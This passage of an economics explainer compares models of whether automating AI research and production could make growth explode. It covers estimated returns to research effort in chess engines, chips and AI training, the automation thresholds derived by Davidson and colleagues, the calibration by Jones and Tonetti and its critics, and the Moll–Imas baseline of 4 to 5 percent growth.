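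Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a fit to the whole history gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. The estimates differ because efficiency growth was not steady, and dividing the rates treats temporary gains as permanent. With the fitted values in the equation at the start of this section, λ times the growth of effort is about 9 percent and β times the growth of efficiency is about 26 percent, so the growth rate was falling by about 17 percent a year. In the long run, 23 percent more testing each year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent.

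The margin of error on r includes 1. The estimate of β is more precise, with a standard error of 0.07, so zero is well outside its margin of error if the model is right. The model may be wrong because developers may run more tests when they expect progress. In that case, some of the apparent effect of testing on progress would actually be the effect of expected progress on testing.

For other fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only one average rate of progress each, and used the number of people publishing papers as research effort. The median estimates of r are:

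- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for the efficiency with which AI systems learn from trial and error, with a range from 0.5 to 3.7
- 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, with a range from 1.3 to 6.9
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, with a range from 0.2 to 3.1

These estimates cannot show whether β is zero, because the statistical method assumes from the start that β is positive, with a median of 1. For computer vision, a single observation narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 4 but hardly moved the median, which ended at 0.99.

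Later work concentrates on AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), combines evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1.

Counting only people can make r look too high, because AI companies also use far more computing for experiments now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, includes both staff and computing. The computing needed to train a model of given ability fell by two thirds each year, so efficiency tripled. Staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, close to Tadepalli's baseline of 1.07.

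However, estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The table shows the r implied by each estimate collected in that paper, first if research effort triples every year and then if it doubles, which is the low end of the estimates of staff growth.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r if effort triples | r if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
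| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

An r of 1 is therefore a reasonable central figure, but it is poorly measured. Research effort is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves this out because this work was probably still a small part of research spending. If it is already a large part, effort is growing much faster than threefold, and efficiency would also have to grow faster for r to stay at 1.

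### Why λ is hard to separate from β

In the American productivity data, steady growth requires λ × 5.15 to equal β × 1.41. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 satisfies this, and so does a λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.37. Telling these pairs apart would require research effort to jump while technology was still at its old level. The immediate rise in growth would reveal λ, and the speed at which it faded would reveal β. But research effort and technology rose smoothly together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate that almost 70 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would.

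The precise values in some models obscure this uncertainty. The β of 0.32 for software in *GATE*, for example, is an assumed λ of 0.4 divided by an r taken from earlier estimates. A λ of 0.8 would have given a β of 0.64. The next table shows the same calculation for several fields.

| Field | r | β if λ = 1 | β if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5.2 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
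| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| AI training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Whole economy | 0.32 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Chips have the β closest to zero in both columns, but neither value is zero. A lower λ brings every β closer to zero without changing r, so it makes runaway growth slower but no more likely.

Some evidence supports low values of both. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira of many earlier estimates. One finds that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows. The other finds that they diminish fairly strongly as more people do research at once.

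The distinction matters more when research effort rises far beyond anything in the data. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects this and adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents coordinate on one project. Effective research effort is then set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

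Suppose λ is 1, β is one half, and automated research effort doubles whenever software does. If the ceiling also doubles, it has no effect, and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If the ceiling rises by only 60 percent per doubling of software, growth still explodes, but each doubling raises the growth rate by 13 percent. If the ceiling rises by 41 percent, the increase exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, and growth is only exponential.

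Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data contain little information about the ceiling. In his model, a measured r below 1 would still rule out a software explosion at fixed computing power, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

### From human researchers to AI ones

Every estimate above comes from a period when people did most of the research. To apply these estimates to AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that this total has the same diminishing returns whatever it consists of. Predicting automated research from historical data requires some assumption like this.

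There are reasons to expect AI to do better. Ekerdt and Wu's explanation would not apply to copies of one model, since all the copies are equally able. Trammell adds that a field could use far more researchers if they were AI copies, because new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and results.

However, copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make AI researchers more varied than human teams, but at present they are much less varied.

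Another problem is that past gains in AI software came while companies were rapidly increasing the computing they used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only until their quality catches up with the amount of training computing. As long as companies keep adding computing, every improvement has its full effect, and r looks high. Once computing stops growing, further improvements add nothing. Real algorithms probably depend less on the amount of computing than this, but some of the measured progress would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips.

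Trammell proposes an experiment that does not rely on human history. Researchers would give progressively larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how far each team gets in a fixed time. Because every team would start from the same level of technology, differences in their progress would reflect λ more than β. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises. Letting the teams continue from their own improved versions could give a separate estimate of β, at least for that one problem.

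## How much automation the calibrated models require

With an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for technology in general, the condition for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues derive for several research sectors becomes

f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A + f_Y > 1

As before, the terms are AI's shares of the tasks in software research, chip research and general technology research, and of the tasks people now do in goods production. The factor of 0.53 is 0.32 divided by labour's exponent of 0.6.

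| What AI automates | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All research and goods production equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | about 100% |
| Research and goods production, in a model with only one sector | 65% |

The chip term accounts for most of the gap between 13 and 65 percent. When AI does 13 percent of the tasks everywhere, chip research supplies about two thirds of the required total. The estimate of r for chips comes from decades of Moore's law and may not hold in the future. If r were 2.5 instead of 5, the first three thresholds would rise to 20, 29 and 40 percent, still well below 65.

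Past progress gives some reason to doubt that automating a fifth of chip research would be enough. If computers had done a fifth of the work all along, chip progress should have sped up as the research workforce grew, but it stayed steady.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. The total is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33, and the singularity comes within six years. That timing is based on recent trends in AI progress, but it also assumes unrealistic investment rates and no bottlenecks.

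Lower investment would postpone the date without changing the condition. Bottlenecks could matter more because they can lower the total in the formula. Suppose that θ is 0.3 outside software research and that 1 percent more AI labour initially adds 0.05 percent to effort there. If AI labour then grows tenfold while AI takes over no new tasks, another 1 percent adds only about 0.0002 percent. The total falls from 1.33 to about 1.002, barely above the threshold.

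AI can avoid this by taking over new tasks quickly enough. The speed-of-automation condition given earlier requires AI's share of tasks outside software to rise from 5 to 21 percent during the first tenfold increase in AI labour, to 57 percent during the second and to 87 percent during the third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth rates of threefold a year for algorithms and 3.3-fold for chips, which together could increase AI labour about tenfold a year. AI would then have to take over 17 percent of people's remaining tasks in the first year, 46 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. The condition is stricter than an explosion requires, but these rates are far above any in the historical record.

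### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti base their model on past automation, which they measure using ChatGPT's classification of tasks. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did were automated each year.

In this framework, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity by itself, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as the machine gets cheaper. If the machine's cost falls 5 percent every year and the worker's would not have, the task costs about half as much after 14 years.

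Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people improve at their individual tasks, plus any productivity growth unrelated to people or machines. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti find the baseline by subtracting the productivity people gain from concentrating on fewer tasks as others are automated. At a θ of 0.3, giving up 1.7 percent of their tasks each year makes people about 2.4 percent more productive. People's measured productivity rose by only 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline is about −0.1 percent. Total productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and machines earned 35 percent of income, which implies a lead of 3.6 percentage points. The lead is larger if firms tended to automate the tasks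 where labour was most expensive.

The productivity data exclude the gains from longer education, which helps explain why they show people hardly improving in 70 years. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today is than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

The weakest part of the analysis is the ChatGPT measure, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their January 2026 draft. If automation was only half as fast as measured, the baseline rises to 1.1 percent and the estimate of the machines' lead drops to 0.1 points, which would leave automation with almost no role in past growth. The results have also changed considerably since January. The January draft found that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary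 of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The March draft gives the 87 percent figure mentioned earlier.

### A slow explosion

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. Ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends more on research. Research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. The model has only one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so software and chips have no feedback loop of their own.

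The calibrated models cover two scenarios. In the first, AI continues past trends, and machines initially keep their lead of 3.6 points a year. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points.

In the March draft, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past trends. Slides from a talk Jones gave in May have slightly higher figures than that draft. They put income per person in 2060 about 15 percent above its level under constant growth, compared with 13 percent in the March draft and 19 percent in the January draft.

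In the May figures, growth under Moore's Law Everywhere starts at 4.7 percent and rises to 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. Income per person in 2040 is 3.2 times as high as it would be with constant growth. Growth accelerates a little more slowly in the March draft, but income still becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

These dates need adjusting because the simulations start in 2020, and the American economy did not switch to 4.7 percent growth that year. If it switched in 2027, the same path would bring 13 percent growth in 2047.

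Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each scenario three ways, with people always keeping 3 percent of tasks, with machines eventually doing everything, and with the human share shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it. If AI continues past trends, all three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth then explodes if machines take over everything, but if people keep 3 percent of tasks, it falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Data from the next few decades might therefore not show which path the economy is on.

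In the intermediate case, a single number determines whether growth explodes:

feedback strength = r × (0.5 + 4.13 × machines' income ÷ people's income)

Here r is one third. An extra 1 percent of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13 percent more productive at theirs. Machines' income settles at a little over half of people's, so the feedback strength is about 0.95. Growth explodes at any value above one. At 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year, though that takes far longer than a century.

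The first scenario is therefore very close to the threshold. A β of 2.85 instead of 3 would cross it, and no estimate of β for the whole economy is that precise. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula based on past growth rates, which puts the strength at about 1 for their baseline, 1.3 if θ is 0.5, and 0.6 if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers suggest. Under Moore's Law Everywhere, the strength is about 2, but the explosion takes roughly 40 years because the tasks people still do hold output back until machines take them over.

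### Criticisms of the calibration

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist ten years ago would have known the basic parts of this model. He considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation, but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different.

One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas firms have good reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. This incentive is very strong at the model's θ of 0.3. If the output of other tasks rises tenfold while one task's output stays the same, spending on that task rises about 215-fold relative to spending on each of the others, so automating it would be very profitable. Some tasks may be hard to automate at any price, but a model without directed research probably overstates how long bottlenecks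 last.

Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. This limitation is important because most of the feedback in the formula used by Davidson and colleagues comes from chips and software. Coey also argues that past values of λ and β may be too pessimistic, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. The first scenario is so close to the threshold that even a small change in these values could decide whether its growth eventually explodes, although the acceleration would still be slow at first.

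Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers. This would partly just relabel what the model already has, because its machines completely replace people in any task they take over. But the change would matter if firms could increase the number of AI workers much faster than other capital. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He also predicts that by around 2030 robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks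 machines will outperform people by 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. If so, it would no longer matter how poorly machines' work substitutes for people's.

The point about the data is sound, because no historical series can show a break that comes after it ends. The rest of the argument depends on a forecast about robots. Jones answers optimists in general by arguing that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In the May slides, Jones cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Cars may be an unusually slow case, because mistakes kill people and regulators have to approve each step. But many remaining human tasks, including the care of children and patients, face the same obstacles.

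### Has AI research begun to accelerate itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether the feedback inside AI research alone is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The condition is

r × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, a continuous rate of about 15 percent per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research 15 percent more productive.

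The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies found no clear effect of AI on engineers' productivity. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its own staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

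Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Faster engineers also don't increase the computing available for experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and θ is one, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

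On the other hand, the threshold might be lower than 15 percent. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent per point. The 9 percent gain per point is also an average, and each point has probably become more valuable as AI improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect of a point rose steadily from zero over those 16 points, the last one added about 17 percent, above the 15 percent threshold. If the total gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the last point added only about 9 percent.

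Other evidence also suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But according to the paper, AI may soon exhaust the improvements it can find alone, and many past gains came from better training data, which AI cannot always produce by itself.

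The calculation leaves out chip research and the wider economy, so a result below the threshold doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues. At 9 percent per point, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises research effort by about 0.56 percent. If 0.56 is the software term in their formula, AI would need to do about 9 percent of chip research to reach the threshold. If engineers' true gain was twofold, the software term falls to 0.28 and the required share rises to 14 percent. Both shares assume that θ is one in chip research.

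### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research accelerates itself, economic growth might not speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI may well improve rapidly at optimising programs, because a computer can quickly check whether a new version is better, but it is much harder to check whether an AI has managed a hospital well.

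Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 32 percent faster, but cuts the effect that a further 1 percent improvement has on broad capabilities by 34 percent. Multiplying 1.32 by 0.66 gives 0.87, so the growth of broad capabilities slows by 13 percent with each doubling. Algorithms would head for a singularity, but growth in the broad capabilities that raise output would slow for most of the way there.

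Such a split could occur if today's computing and data were enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but practical work needed data that nobody had collected. The gap might also close, for example if an AI optimized only for benchmark scores discovered a method for learning from very few examples, which would then help in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect rapid progress in areas such as mathematics and software development and slow progress elsewhere.

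Public opposition could also weaken the loop by limiting the supply of computing. The paper cites a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### From capable AI to GDP

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode but the effect on output to be much smaller. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast.

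They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Most people would regard a doubling of income in 15 years as a huge change, yet it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, the economy would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten for income to double within the 15 years.

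Moll and Imas acknowledge that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion. They argue that it does so only under five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
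- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

Baumol's cost disease threatens the second assumption. The fifth isn't necessary for double-digit growth. Suppose machines make all the goods, produce output worth 40 percent of their own value each year, and wear out at 5 percent a year. Output then grows by 10 percent a year with constant technology if the economy invests 37.5 percent of its output. Double-digit growth without better technology would therefore require almost twice the 20 percent investment rate in the model of Jones and Tonetti. Rapid progress in technology would also speed up automation and make investment more profitable, so a person who accepts the fifth assumption should find the first and third more likely.

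Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet and still be wrong about the baseline, for example if growth reached 12 percent.

They also point out that Anthropic's own economic scenarios are mostly consistent with their view. Growth stays well within single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent. Even Moore's Law Everywhere takes a little over 15 years from its start to reach 10 percent, which puts that point just outside the period Moll and Imas consider.

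### Which assumptions produce which results

The models differ in the number of research sectors and in θ, but they differ most in the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti start with machines taking over about 2 to 4 percent of people's remaining tasks a year, whereas the calculation with tenfold growth in AI labour required 17 percent in the first year. The assumed speed of automation is also the assumption that new data can test soonest, since it concerns which tasks machines take over each year.

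| Model | Research sectors | β if λ = 1 | θ | Speed of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sector condition | One | 3.1 | 1 | One step to a fixed share | Explosive above 65% |
| Davidson and colleagues, condition | Software, chips, general technology | 1, 0.2 and 3.1 | 1 | One step to a fixed share | Explosive above 13% |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | Software, chips, general technology | 1, 0.2 and 3.1 | 1 | All software research and 5% elsewhere | Singularity within six years |
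| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the past | One | 3 | 0.3 | About 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, Moore's Law Everywhere | One | 3 | 0.3 | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 13% growth 20 years after the start |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | AI algorithms only | About 1 | No fixed value | 9% more research effort per point of capability | Below the 15% needed, but rising |
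| Moll and Imas | No single model | No fixed value | No fixed value | Slow and uneven across the economy | 4–5% growth as a baseline |
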